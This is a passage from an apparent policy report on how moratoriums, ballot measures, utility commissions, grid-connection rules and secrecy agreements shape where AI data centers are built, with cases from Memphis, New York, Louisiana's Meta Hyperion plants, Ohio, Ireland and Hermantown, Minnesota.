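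On October 20, 2026, more than two years after Colossus opened, Memphis's city council split 6–6 on an 18-month halt to new data centers, then passed a 135-day halt by 7–5 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

### Local moratoriums

A moratorium is the quickest way for a town with a code like Lansing's to gain time to write permanent rules. Most moratoriums last six to twelve months, according to *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a website that maps them. A few local governments in Washington State paused cryptocurrency mines in 2018, but there were few other moratoriums until 2025.

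Since then moratoriums have multiplied so fast that counts of them differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* (2026) cited a tracker that listed eight in May 2025 and 78 a year later. At the end of June, Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported that The Information, a technology publication, had counted more than 300 bans and pauses since 2023, most of them from 2026. In August the National League of Cities found only 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium, though the true figure was probably higher, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). In September, Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* for GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings, counted 632 by searching the meeting records of more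 than 9,000 cities and counties. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave its lower figure in October.

The totals probably differ so widely more because some compilers searched harder than others than because they disagree about what happened. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even 500 is little more than 1 percent, although many of the rest are too small or remote to attract a data center. The pauses are also poorly located to stop much construction. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities were going to rural areas.

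The nine moratoria listed in Urbano's newsletter for one week of September 2026 give a fair idea of what a typical moratorium does. Where the newsletter gives a length, they last from 120 days to 18 months. Three of the nine places (Alachua in Florida, Foley in Alabama and Woodburn in Oregon) had no project to stop. Two more, Statesville in North Carolina and Lima in Ohio, exempted a data center already under construction. Only McDonald, Ohio, responded directly to a new proposal, passing a one-year pause the day after a developer presented plans for eight to twelve buildings at an old steel mill. Like Alachua, Foley and Woodburn, Boise, Idaho, had no applications for very large data centers when it adopted its moratorium on November 10.

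Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, treats such early action as a new phase, in which governments write rules before any developer arrives. This timing is better for public influence because a council with no pending application has time to think, no developer threatening to sue and no vested rights to respect. The early timing also helps explain why the bans have so far delayed little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the affected capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected online in 2027.

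A moratorium can have a real effect when a large project is pending. On May 7, 2026, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300-megawatt data center. The board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium that night, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Charlotte, North Carolina, had less to gain when its council unanimously adopted a 150-day pause in June, because one of the two projects that campaigners had opposed was already under construction. In *Data centers face moratorium fever from NC local governments*, Thomae (2026) quotes a campaigner who went door to door near that site and found that many residents had not known about it.

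Some local moratoriums lead to lasting restrictions. Groton, Connecticut, went from a one-year moratorium to a ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Woodford County, Kentucky, passed a permanent ban in September 2026. Such bans are exceptions. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most local moratoriums as time for officials to create development standards. It adds that a patchwork of new rules makes projects slower and more expensive, since companies have to lobby hundreds of local governments. Writing the standards is also slow. Marshalltown, Iowa, gave itself 120 days from August to do it. On November 9 its council debated the draft zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission. Brookings argues that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather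 data and bring legislators, companies and residents together, which is hard to do in 120 days.

### New York and Maine

New York was the first state to impose a statewide pause on large data centers. In May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out "a flat-out moratorium". On June 4 the legislature passed one anyway, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill that summer, but on July 14 she issued a narrower moratorium, Executive Order No. 62.

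The order covers data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. It requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop work on discretionary permits whose applications were not complete by July 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetland, air, water and stormwater permits among those the order may affect. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that the order does not cover local permits, so towns can still approve projects that the state will not yet permit.

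The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which works for the state's utility commission, finishes a general study of the industry's effects on power, water, air quality and host communities. The department must take public comment on the study, and if the study runs late, the pause will last longer. Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no such deadline.

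Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reported that thirty applications were pending in October. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that one of the projects in doubt was TeraWulf's, which had narrowly won a zoning code vote in December before the state's July order affected it. In East Fishkill, where a developer had proposed a one-gigawatt data center, the town board unanimously adopted a three-year local moratorium. *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026) quotes the governor's promise that data centers "will only go in communities that want them". Some communities do want them, such as Massena, where the town board rejected a local moratorium in September and so removed the town-level barrier to a 400-megawatt project.

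The state's guidance suggests that host communities ask for $1 million in local benefits per megawatt. At that rate, the East Fishkill project would bring its neighbors about $1 billion. That is roughly 3 percent of what the Abilene campus cost to build, so a developer could pay it with little change to its plans.

The legislature's bill is stricter. It would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more, and Campbell reports that they would have to produce their own energy, part of it renewable. The text published by the New York State Senate also requires the company to pay for a public hearing and explain there how it will reduce harm to the host community. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the governor's order. Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill, which had not yet reached her desk on December 2. Dalban (2026), in *New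 York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

Hochul's change of mind between May and July is some evidence for Astra Taylor's view that local resistance can move politicians. Voters backed the moratorium by two to one in an August poll, and Hochul made it central to her reelection campaign. But only 2 percent of likely voters called data centers their most important issue, and the policies that followed deal with electricity, water and payments to towns, not with AI models.

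Maine's legislature passed a statewide 18-month moratorium on large data centers before New York's Assembly approved a one-year pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). She vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where many people had lost their jobs.

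Legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by August, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond mention a Texas moratorium of August 3, pending a state audit.

### Ballot measures in 2026

Greenwood, using figures from the election reference site Ballotpedia, counts at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, the day after the midterm elections, and chose tighter control in 46, either by approving a restriction or by rejecting a proposal that would have encouraged development.

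The result is too lopsided to be due to chance, but these 47 electorates were not a random sample. Measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already organized, usually because opponents put them there.

The measures differ in what they let voters decide. One in Monterey Park, California, proposed to prohibit data centers outright. Others add a step to the approval process, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. A proposal in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require a public vote on developments worth more than $450 million, and one in Nevada would require a vote on data centers in parts of the Eldorado Valley. Port Washington, Wisconsin, now requires voters' approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, but the rule came too late for the Stargate campus already under construction there. Under a standing requirement like these, a developer cannot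 avoid the public by choosing a parcel where zoning allows the project by right.

### When the state takes the decision, or gives it back

Towns and counties have only the powers their state allows them. In Texas, counties have no general authority to zone land. Hood County commissioners rejected a proposal to pause data centers after a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to do so and threatened legal action, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*.

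West Virginia has gone further with a 2025 law that bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". Residents can then formally comment only on the state's own permits. In Tucker County, people learned in 2025 of plans for a gas plant to power a data center from an air permit application that the developer had heavily redacted. That permit was their only formal chance to comment, and an air agency can consider only whether a plant will meet the pollution limits.

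Florida's legislature moved in the opposite direction in 2026, with a bill to protect local governments' planning powers over very large electricity users. Other states may go either way. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) noted in April that legislatures were considering both bills to override local moratoriums and bills to authorize them. The paper also covers moratoriums on wind, solar and battery projects, where states have already split. In 2021, Ohio let counties keep out large wind and solar farms. In 2023, Michigan let developers of such projects go to the state utility commission if a township's rules were stricter than the state's.

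State control can sometimes benefit the public. A developer that one town rejects can try the next, but a state can set one rule for both towns, as New York's order did. But it also gives companies one government to lobby instead of hundreds.

### Ministers' powers in England

A developer needs planning permission to build a new hyperscale data center in England, which has no by-right route for such projects. The local council must consult the public, and councillors or planning officers weigh the proposal against the local plan and other land-use considerations. The target for deciding a major application is 13 weeks, or 16 if it needs a full environmental assessment. In principle, this process is more open than the one in many American counties.

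The council's refusal is much less final, though. A developer can appeal to a national inspectorate, while neighbors who oppose an approval can only ask a court to review whether it was lawful. Ministers can also take a decision away from the council by "calling in" an application, or from the inspector by "recovering" an appeal. Buckinghamshire Council refused a 90-megawatt data center on a former landfill at Iver, west of London. The developer appealed, and in July 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved it. Two campaign groups challenged the approval in court, and in January 2026 the government conceded that it had made an error over the project's environmental effects and that the permission should not stand.

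Since that month, data center developers have also been able to ask ministers to treat a project as nationally significant infrastructure, in which case a minister decides on it from the start instead of the council. Inspectors have six months to examine the proposal and three more to report, and the minister then has three months to decide. The council and residents can submit evidence.

Unlike an American zoning board, a minister can openly consider what the computing is for. Since December 2024, the government has asked English councils, through national planning policy, to plan for data centers as part of a modern economy, and Rayner treated the need for more capacity as a reason to approve the Iver scheme. National AI policy therefore already counts in favor of approval in English planning decisions.

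## Utility regulators and long-term power contracts

A utility commission deals with a data center as a customer, sometimes a very large one, rather than as a use of land, as a planning board does. Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, would use about three times as much electricity a year as the city of New Orleans, according to *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025), a press release from the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that fought the plan.

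A utility usually has a monopoly in its territory, and it must serve the customers there. It earns a return on much of what it builds, which gives it a reason to build too much. State commissions are meant to limit this by controlling rates and special contracts. Where utilities own power plants, as in Louisiana, the commission also decides whether a utility may build a plant and recover the cost from its customers. Commissions do not normally decide whether a data center should be built.

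Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, but voters elect them in about ten, including Louisiana. Voters in Georgia, which also elects its commissioners, replaced two of them in November 2025 after a campaign about rising electricity bills.

### How a contested case runs

If anyone disputes a utility's request, the commission holds a proceeding similar to a trial. The table shows the usual stages alongside the first Hyperion case. The dates and counts come from Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) and the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025).

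| Stage | What happens | Hyperion's first three gas plants |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The utility files its request and supporting testimony | October 30, 2024 |
| Intervention | Groups with a stake in the outcome join as parties | Ten intervenors |
| Discovery | Parties demand documents and answers from one another | More than 1,400 requests |
| Sworn evidence | Each side's experts file written testimony and reply to the others | April 11 to May 30, 2025 |
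| Settlement | Some or all parties agree on terms | Signed July 11, 2025 |
| Hearing | Lawyers cross-examine witnesses before an administrative law judge | July 15–17, 2025, with seven live witnesses |
| Recommendation | The judge proposes a decision | Skipped |
| Order | Commissioners vote, and the losing side can go to court | August 20, 2025, by 4–1 |

An intervenor can make the utility answer questions, submit testimony from its own experts and appeal if it loses. All of this takes lawyers and money. The Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, together filed testimony from three experts. Residents who don't intervene can speak for a few minutes at the commission's meetings, but they cannot question witnesses or demand documents.

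### The gas plants for Hyperion

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, asked state regulators to let it build three gas plants to power a Meta data center. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) gives the plants' combined capacity as 2,262 megawatts. Tomich's *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion* (2025) puts their estimated cost at more than $3 billion. Meta announced the data center in December 2024, about five weeks after Entergy applied, and soon began preparing the site. The data center was already under construction when regulators voted on how to power it.

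Intervenors with different interests joined the case, including Walmart, Occidental Chemical, an association of large industrial power users, two electric cooperatives, a housing group and the Sierra Club. Meta did not join, although its contract with Entergy was the reason for the case.

Five parties signed the settlement: Entergy, the commission's own staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. It approved the three plants as Entergy had described them and exempted them from the usual competitive bidding. In return Entergy accepted several conditions, none of which concerned what Meta would do with the campus's computers. Entergy must report on construction every quarter, and the commission can later disallow any spending it finds imprudent. Other customers will not pay for grid upgrades needed solely because of the campus. Entergy also promised its best efforts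 to bring forward 500 megawatts of solar power within six months, and agreed to study what would happen to the grid if the computers suddenly stopped drawing power.

The hardest issue was that Meta's contract runs for 15 years, while gas plants of this kind usually last 30 years or more. The settlement treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers, so their costs go into general rates. Meta's payments are meant to offset those costs while the contract lasts. If Meta ends the contract early, it owes a termination fee, and Entergy must ask the commission how to use the money.

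The public could not read the contract. Entergy filed its most sensitive material under seal, and intervenors could see it only after signing confidentiality agreements. The settlement's public terms mention the termination fee but not the amount. Each year Entergy will tell the commission's staff how much power Meta uses and how much it pays, and the staff must keep those figures confidential. The commissioners approved the plants because of the contract, but the settlement states that the commission is not approving the contract itself.

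They also moved quickly, using a procedural rule to take the case directly instead of waiting for the judge's recommendation. RTO Insider's *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule* reported that the vote came two months earlier than first planned. The whole case took less than ten months. The parties to the settlement had argued that a prompt vote would show companies that the commission had "the flexibility and agility to act at the new speed of business". Entergy Louisiana said the investments would benefit all its customers, while the Alliance said the approval was rushed and gave them too little protection.

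### Seven more plants

Meta has since decided to double the campus, and Entergy has asked to build seven more gas plants for it. Alliance for Affordable Energy's *PSC sets process in motion to benefit monopoly utilities and Big Tech* puts the cost at over $22 billion. Governor Jeff Landry had signed an executive order in December 2025 that opened the way to faster reviews of large projects, and the commission voted 4–1 to use the fast track. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan thought a final vote in December 2026 left "enough time to make good policy", Louisiana Radio Network reported. According to the Alliance, the commission again let Entergy skip the judge's recommendation. The commission also ordered every organization that takes part in its cases to disclose its funding.

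At the intervenors' request, a judge ordered Meta to hand over information that only it had about its investment, the permanent jobs it would create and the power it would need. Meta appealed to the commissioners, who voted 3–1 on August 12 to overrule the judge (McEwen, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026). More than 40 residents had come to urge them to uphold the judge's order, according to Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information* (2026).

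A day before that vote, Hawkins (2026), in *Tracked changes*, reported that an Entergy vice president had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions supporting projects for Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. In November one of the three plants already approved was over its original budget, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*. Local groups have asked a court to stop the commission's December 16 vote on the seven new plants, arguing that the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

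The two cases give mixed support to the premise that power decisions are open. Outsiders obtained more than a thousand answers from a utility and persuaded a judge to subpoena one of the world's largest companies, neither of which they could have done through a zoning hearing. But three commissioners canceled the subpoena in an afternoon, and the second case, which involves more than twice as many plants, has been on the fast track from early on.

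### Large-load tariffs

Meta and Entergy negotiated their contract in private. Many states now prefer a large-load tariff, a set of standard terms that the commission approves and the utility publishes. Ohio has one of the best-known tariffs. In March 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers around Columbus because it could not supply all of them. It proposed a tariff in May 2024, and the state commission approved a version in July 2025 over the objections of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

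The tariff applies to new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. Its main terms are:

- **Minimum payment:** the customer pays for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less.
- **Term:** the contract lasts up to 12 years, including as many as four in which the customer builds up to its full demand.
- **Collateral:** a customer without strong credit must put up security for its payments.
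- **Exit fee:** a customer that leaves early owes three years of minimum charges.

AEP Ohio owns the wires but not power plants, and its large customers buy their energy from other suppliers. The minimum payment therefore covers the cost of delivering electricity, which is only part of the bill.

Suppose a developer reserves 500 megawatts but uses only 300 once the build-up period is over. It must pay for at least 85 percent of its reservation, or 425 megawatts, so it pays for 125 megawatts it does not use. If delivery costs $6,000 per megawatt each month (a round number for illustration), the monthly bill is $2.55 million instead of $1.8 million, a difference of $9 million a year. Leaving early would cost about $92 million. If the developer had reserved 350 megawatts, the minimum would have been just under 300, and it would have paid only for what it used.

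The tariff cut AEP Ohio's queue of data center requests from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some of the missing 17 gigawatts were probably speculative or duplicate requests, like many of those in Texas. Others may have been real projects that went to another utility or switched to on-site power. The totals do not show how much of the drop came from each group.

The charges are unlikely to stop a developer that is serious about building. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt, a 500-megawatt AI data center costs around $15 billion to build and equip. The $9 million a year in the example is 0.06 percent of that.

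A tariff also means the public can take part when the terms are set, but not each time a data center signs up. Consumer advocates and technology companies argued over Ohio's terms for more than a year in an open case. A data center that accepts those terms can now sign up without a commission case of its own. This is a little like building by right under a zoning code, where a project that follows the rules doesn't need its own hearing.

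### The federal orders of 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and the high-voltage lines that carry power between states. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to set standard rules for connecting very large customers to those lines. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, which run the transmission network and power markets across much of the country.

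FERC gave each operator 60 days to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. Its announcement summarized the reforms it wanted in five groups: faster studies of new requests, protection against shifting costs to other customers, rules for data centers with their own generators, new services for customers willing to cut their power use at times, and joint studies of data centers and nearby power plants. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, described the orders as less than the Trump administration had wanted. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would write the rules itself if the operators failed to, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

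The most important order went to PJM, the largest US grid operator. PJM serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, as well as Washington, DC, and its territory includes Northern Virginia. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of them coming from data centers. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules were unreasonable, partly because they did not ensure that PJM or its transmission owners would study a large request within 60 to 90 days. FERC proposed to define a large customer as one that needs at least 50 megawatts at a single site.

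The same FERC order leaves states in control of the terms on which utilities sell power to data centers, which companies may sell it, and where developers may build. A state commission could therefore hold the same hearings as before, while the engineering studies went faster.

PJM had meanwhile drawn up its own plan for the years when data centers would be added faster than power plants. A new data center could connect without bringing new supply, but PJM would cut that center's power first when the grid ran short. Power Magazine reported that the plan would cover large customers entering service after June 1, 2027. FERC rejected most of it on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reported that FERC held that the plan intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. Two small pieces survived, according to Marcellus Drilling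 News' *Strike Two* (2026). Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, still expected a big change in how PJM tracks and manages very large users.

The grid operators filed their main proposals on November 16. PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own supply, and clearer information about costs. FERC has not yet ruled on these plans.

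### Whether faster connection leaves less time to object

A shorter wait for power would shorten a project's lead time. It would shorten the decision window only if the public had been using the wait to influence the project, and the public has no role in much of it. The grid operator and the utility conduct engineering studies of the request and often keep the customer's name confidential. Residents lose little if these studies take one year instead of three.

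States lose more from faster grid connections if the wait for power comes after a project is public. A wait of several years gives a state time to write a tariff, hold an election or tighten its permit rules before the chips arrive. New York's pause could apply to projects because they still lacked permits, and a faster grid would leave fewer projects in that position. Governments may also feel pressure to speed up their own reviews. Louisiana's commission has already shortened its review for the sake of speed, though no federal order required it.

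Long waits for grid connections can also reduce public oversight, because they are a main reason developers build their own generators, which puts much of their power supply outside the utility commission's view. If connections were faster, more developers might stay on the grid and accept a tariff or a contested case. How many would do so depends on whether PJM and other grid operators can actually deliver power in a year or two, which faster studies alone can't ensure where new transmission lines are needed.

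### Ireland's connection policy

Ireland used grid connections to restrict data centers before any American state did. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024. In November 2021 the national energy regulator told the grid companies to assess each data center seeking a connection by its location, whether it could supply its own power and whether it would reduce demand when electricity was short. The transmission operator, EirGrid, then indicated that it would make no new connection offers around Dublin until about 2028. This amounted to a moratorium in Dublin, where most of the industry was, although no legislature had passed one.

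The regulator published a draft of a permanent policy in February 2025, took comments and issued a final decision that December. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand it requests, and make that supply available to the national electricity market. It must also meet at least 80 percent of its annual demand with new Irish renewable power, and has six years to reach that level.

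Like the rule PJM tried to adopt, the first requirement pushes data centers to bring their own supply. PJM's attempt failed partly because American law divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. Ireland has a single national regulator, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by moving elsewhere in Ireland, though it can still move to another country. The public could comment on the Irish rule before it took effect.

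Irish environmental groups objected that much of the matching generation would burn gas. The policy may therefore protect the grid but leave the country with more fossil fuel plants. Like the American tariffs, it deals with how much power a data center draws and where that power comes from.

### Power behind the meter

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a data center gets from generators on or beside its site and that doesn't pass through the public grid. A utility commission examines a data center mainly because other customers might have to pay for the power plants and lines that serve it. A developer that builds its own plant largely removes that reason, because the commission has no utility investment to approve and no cost to spread among customers. The commission therefore may not hold a contested case, with intervenors and discovery.

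The plant still needs an air permit, though xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had one. Some states also have a siting board for power plants. In 2025, Ohio's board approved gas plants that the pipeline company Williams is building to directly supply Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany. The campus is in AEP Ohio's territory, but the state's data center tariff does not apply to these plants, which provide some of the campus's power.

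Few developers want to do without the grid, because generators break down and need maintenance. Developers who connect for backup are again subject to federal and state rules. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to create new services for data centers that share a site with a power plant. One of these gives the data centers an interruptible supply while they wait for grid upgrades, so they can start sooner, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The law firm notes that developers still have to comply with state laws on who may sell electricity.

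FERC has also objected to the way PJM charges such customers. PJM let them subtract their own generation from their demand when it calculated what they owed for transmission. A large user could pay very little for a grid that it relied on whenever its generator failed. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) says that in June FERC found these rules unreasonable for a second time. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and for Louisiana, told FERC that it would propose a fast track for generators that serve a data center next door and send no power to the wider grid (Climate Solutions Law (2026)).

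### Who pays if the demand does not last

A utility recovers the cost of a power plant over decades. If the customer it built the plant for leaves early or uses less power than expected, the unrecovered part is called a stranded cost. The commission must divide it between the utility's shareholders and its other customers.

The Hyperion contract shows how large the unrecovered cost could be. Suppose the three plants cost $3 billion and Entergy recovers that in equal amounts over 30 years. When Meta's 15-year contract ends, $1.5 billion would still have to be recovered. Meta could go on paying if it renewed, but if it left, Entergy's other customers would take over plants that are half paid for. Whether that would be a good deal for them depends on whether they need the power.

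Entergy's long-range plan already assumed it would need four new gas units between 2041 and 2044, and Meta's plants could take their place. But that assumption relies on a forecast of demand more than 15 years ahead. Arbaje (2026), in *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks*, argues that the expansion, which involves seven plants instead of three, moves more of the risk onto Entergy's other customers.

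Much shorter forecasts have recently been wrong. PJM planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of new supply to cover an expected shortage. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who say the amount could fall to as little as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers. PJM had not yet signed the contracts, but if it had already bought the full amount, its customers could have been paying for more than ten times what they needed.

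Minimum payments, collateral and exit fees reduce this risk but do not remove it. Ohio's tariff binds a customer for 12 years at most, while a transmission line can last 40 or more. A guarantee is also of little use if the company behind it cannot pay, and that company may be a small subsidiary unless the parent signs as well. In Louisiana the customer is a Meta subsidiary, Laidley LLC, and the settlement requires Entergy to make sure the parent signs its guarantees.

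Long commitments also limit what a later government can do. Under the Louisiana settlement, Entergy is entitled to a reasonable opportunity to recover whatever it prudently spends on the three plants. Commissioners elected in 2030 will inherit that commitment. If they or the legislature then wanted a smaller campus, Entergy's other customers could have to pay for idle plants, so even households that opposed Hyperion in 2025 may by then have a financial interest in keeping its power use high.

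## Whether these procedures amount to deliberation

Planning boards and utility commissions let outsiders speak, and sometimes let them stop a project. The argument for steering AI through these bodies needs more than that. It needs deliberation, and a procedure must pass four tests to count as that:

1. Who takes part, and do they resemble the people affected?
2. What do they know while the decision is still open?
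3. Do they exchange reasons, or only state positions?
4. Does the result affect the decision?

France has an independent commission, the CNDP, that oversees public debate on large projects. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025) lists the commission's principles, which include transparent information, reasoned argument, equal treatment and the inclusion of everyone concerned. These principles cover the first three tests, but none on the list covers the fourth, and the commission has no power over the projects themselves.

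The table applies the tests to five procedures. The last is a mini-public, a group chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is the best-known kind.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they know | Exchange of reasons | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Whoever can come and wait | What officials and the developer have released | Little; speakers take turns and officials need not answer | Officials vote afterwards and may ignore it |
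| Referendum | All voters who turn out | Mostly what the campaigns tell them | Optional | Usually binding |
| Contested utility case | Parties with lawyers and a recognized interest | A great deal, some of it under seal | Strong; witnesses answer under oath | Strong, unless commissioners cut the case short |
| Study period under a moratorium | Whoever officials invite | Potentially a great deal | Depends on the design | Officials may turn the findings into rules |
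| Mini-public | A cross-section of the population | Briefings from experts who disagree | Strong; small groups with facilitators | Usually advisory |

None of the five procedures is designed to pass every test. The utility case does best on reasons and worst on inclusion. The referendum does nearly the opposite, since every vote counts equally and nobody has to give or hear a reason. A moratorium allows time for deliberation but does not require any, although New York's order at least requires the state to take comments on its study.

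Hearings are the procedure most people encounter, and they are weak on three of the four tests. In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) argue that hearings often favor the loudest participants and take place after officials have effectively decided. They recommend citizens' assemblies, which Chwalisz's organization, DemocracyNext, exists to promote.

Courts can narrow participation further. In August 2026 a Wyoming judge dismissed residents' request to review a county permit for a data center near Evanston because they had not shown how the approval harmed them (Manchester, 2026, *Judge dismisses citizens' request for data center permit review*). A neighbor can try to meet that standard with evidence about a well or noise levels, but someone who objects to AI's effect on the labor market probably can't, because that harm has no special connection to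 the site.

### What Hermantown knew, and when

Hermantown is a small city outside Duluth, Minnesota. The company behind its data center is Google, not Microsoft as Tran's account says. According to the A-Mark Foundation (2026), officials from the utility Minnesota Power told the city administrator in early summer 2024 that a construction firm, Mortenson, wanted to build a large campus there for an unnamed corporation. An assistant administrator signed a secrecy agreement with Mortenson. In September the administrator told the mayor about a billion-dollar data center, then emailed colleagues that the mayor had replied "wow." The Minnesota Star Tribune's *50-foot-tall buildings, noise levels among details revealed in new filings* (2025) describes that email and others in which officials discussed the project's size and water supply.

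The public learned that the project was a data center a year later, when the Minnesota Star Tribune obtained public records. By then, according to the newspaper's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025), the city had changed its land-use plans, carried out a preliminary environmental review of the site, and turned away neighbors who asked whether a data center was coming. The city argued that a developer should finish preparing its proposal before officials evaluate it. But the city itself rewrote the land-use plan, and the neighbors had an interest in that too.

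About a month after the news broke, the council voted 4–0 to rezone more than 200 acres. Nearly 300 people attended, as MPR News reported in *Lawsuit alleges Hermantown kept public in dark over data center proposal* (2025). That December, the city still would not name the company.

The final local votes came on October 30, 2026. Protesters had shut down a meeting four days earlier with two hours of chanting, so the city limited attendance to 85, closed the overflow room and offered a video link. Residents spoke for four hours at three minutes each, enough time for at most 80 speakers. The council then talked for about an hour and approved everything unanimously just before midnight. Councilmember John Geissler explained, "What we've done tonight is not about AI" (MPR News, *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting*, 2026).

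By that night, residents knew the company's name and had had a year to study the application, which included noise modeling and building plans. Hermantown therefore did better than Tucson, where people had only weeks. But the council had voted at the start of that year on the rezoning, the decision over which it had the most discretion.

Lawsuits can still force more information to be made public. Three are pending in Hermantown, one of them over the environmental review. In Pine Island, where Google plans another Minnesota data center, a settlement with an environmental group requires a new assessment supervised by the state pollution agency, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026).

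### How secrecy agreements work

Developers usually will not discuss details until officials sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal what the developer tells them. When the developer Oppidan emailed North Mankato, Minnesota, to ask for one, the city agreed in five minutes.

Developers often also use a code name and a front company. In Rosemount, Minnesota, Meta appeared as Jimnist LLC, and officials called its project "Bigfoot" for more than a year. One Meta representative emailed a university under the name "Ken Confidential." The city approved the rezoning without saying publicly that the project was a data center.

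Nondisclosure agreements are common in data center projects. Eric Bonds, a sociologist in Virginia, and a research partner found them in at least 25 of the 31 projects they surveyed there, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In Wisconsin, reporters found them in four of seven major projects, according to WPR's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals*. Eight of the 12 Minnesota cities that the Star Tribune asked had signed at least one.

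Companies use nondisclosure agreements to protect trade secrets and keep rivals away from a promising site. Wes Cummins, who runs the developer Applied Digital, says the agreements keep local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules, since news of a new campus could move a listed company's share price. He concedes that secrecy "just feels sneaky to people." Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that without such agreements the state's work "just doesn't happen."

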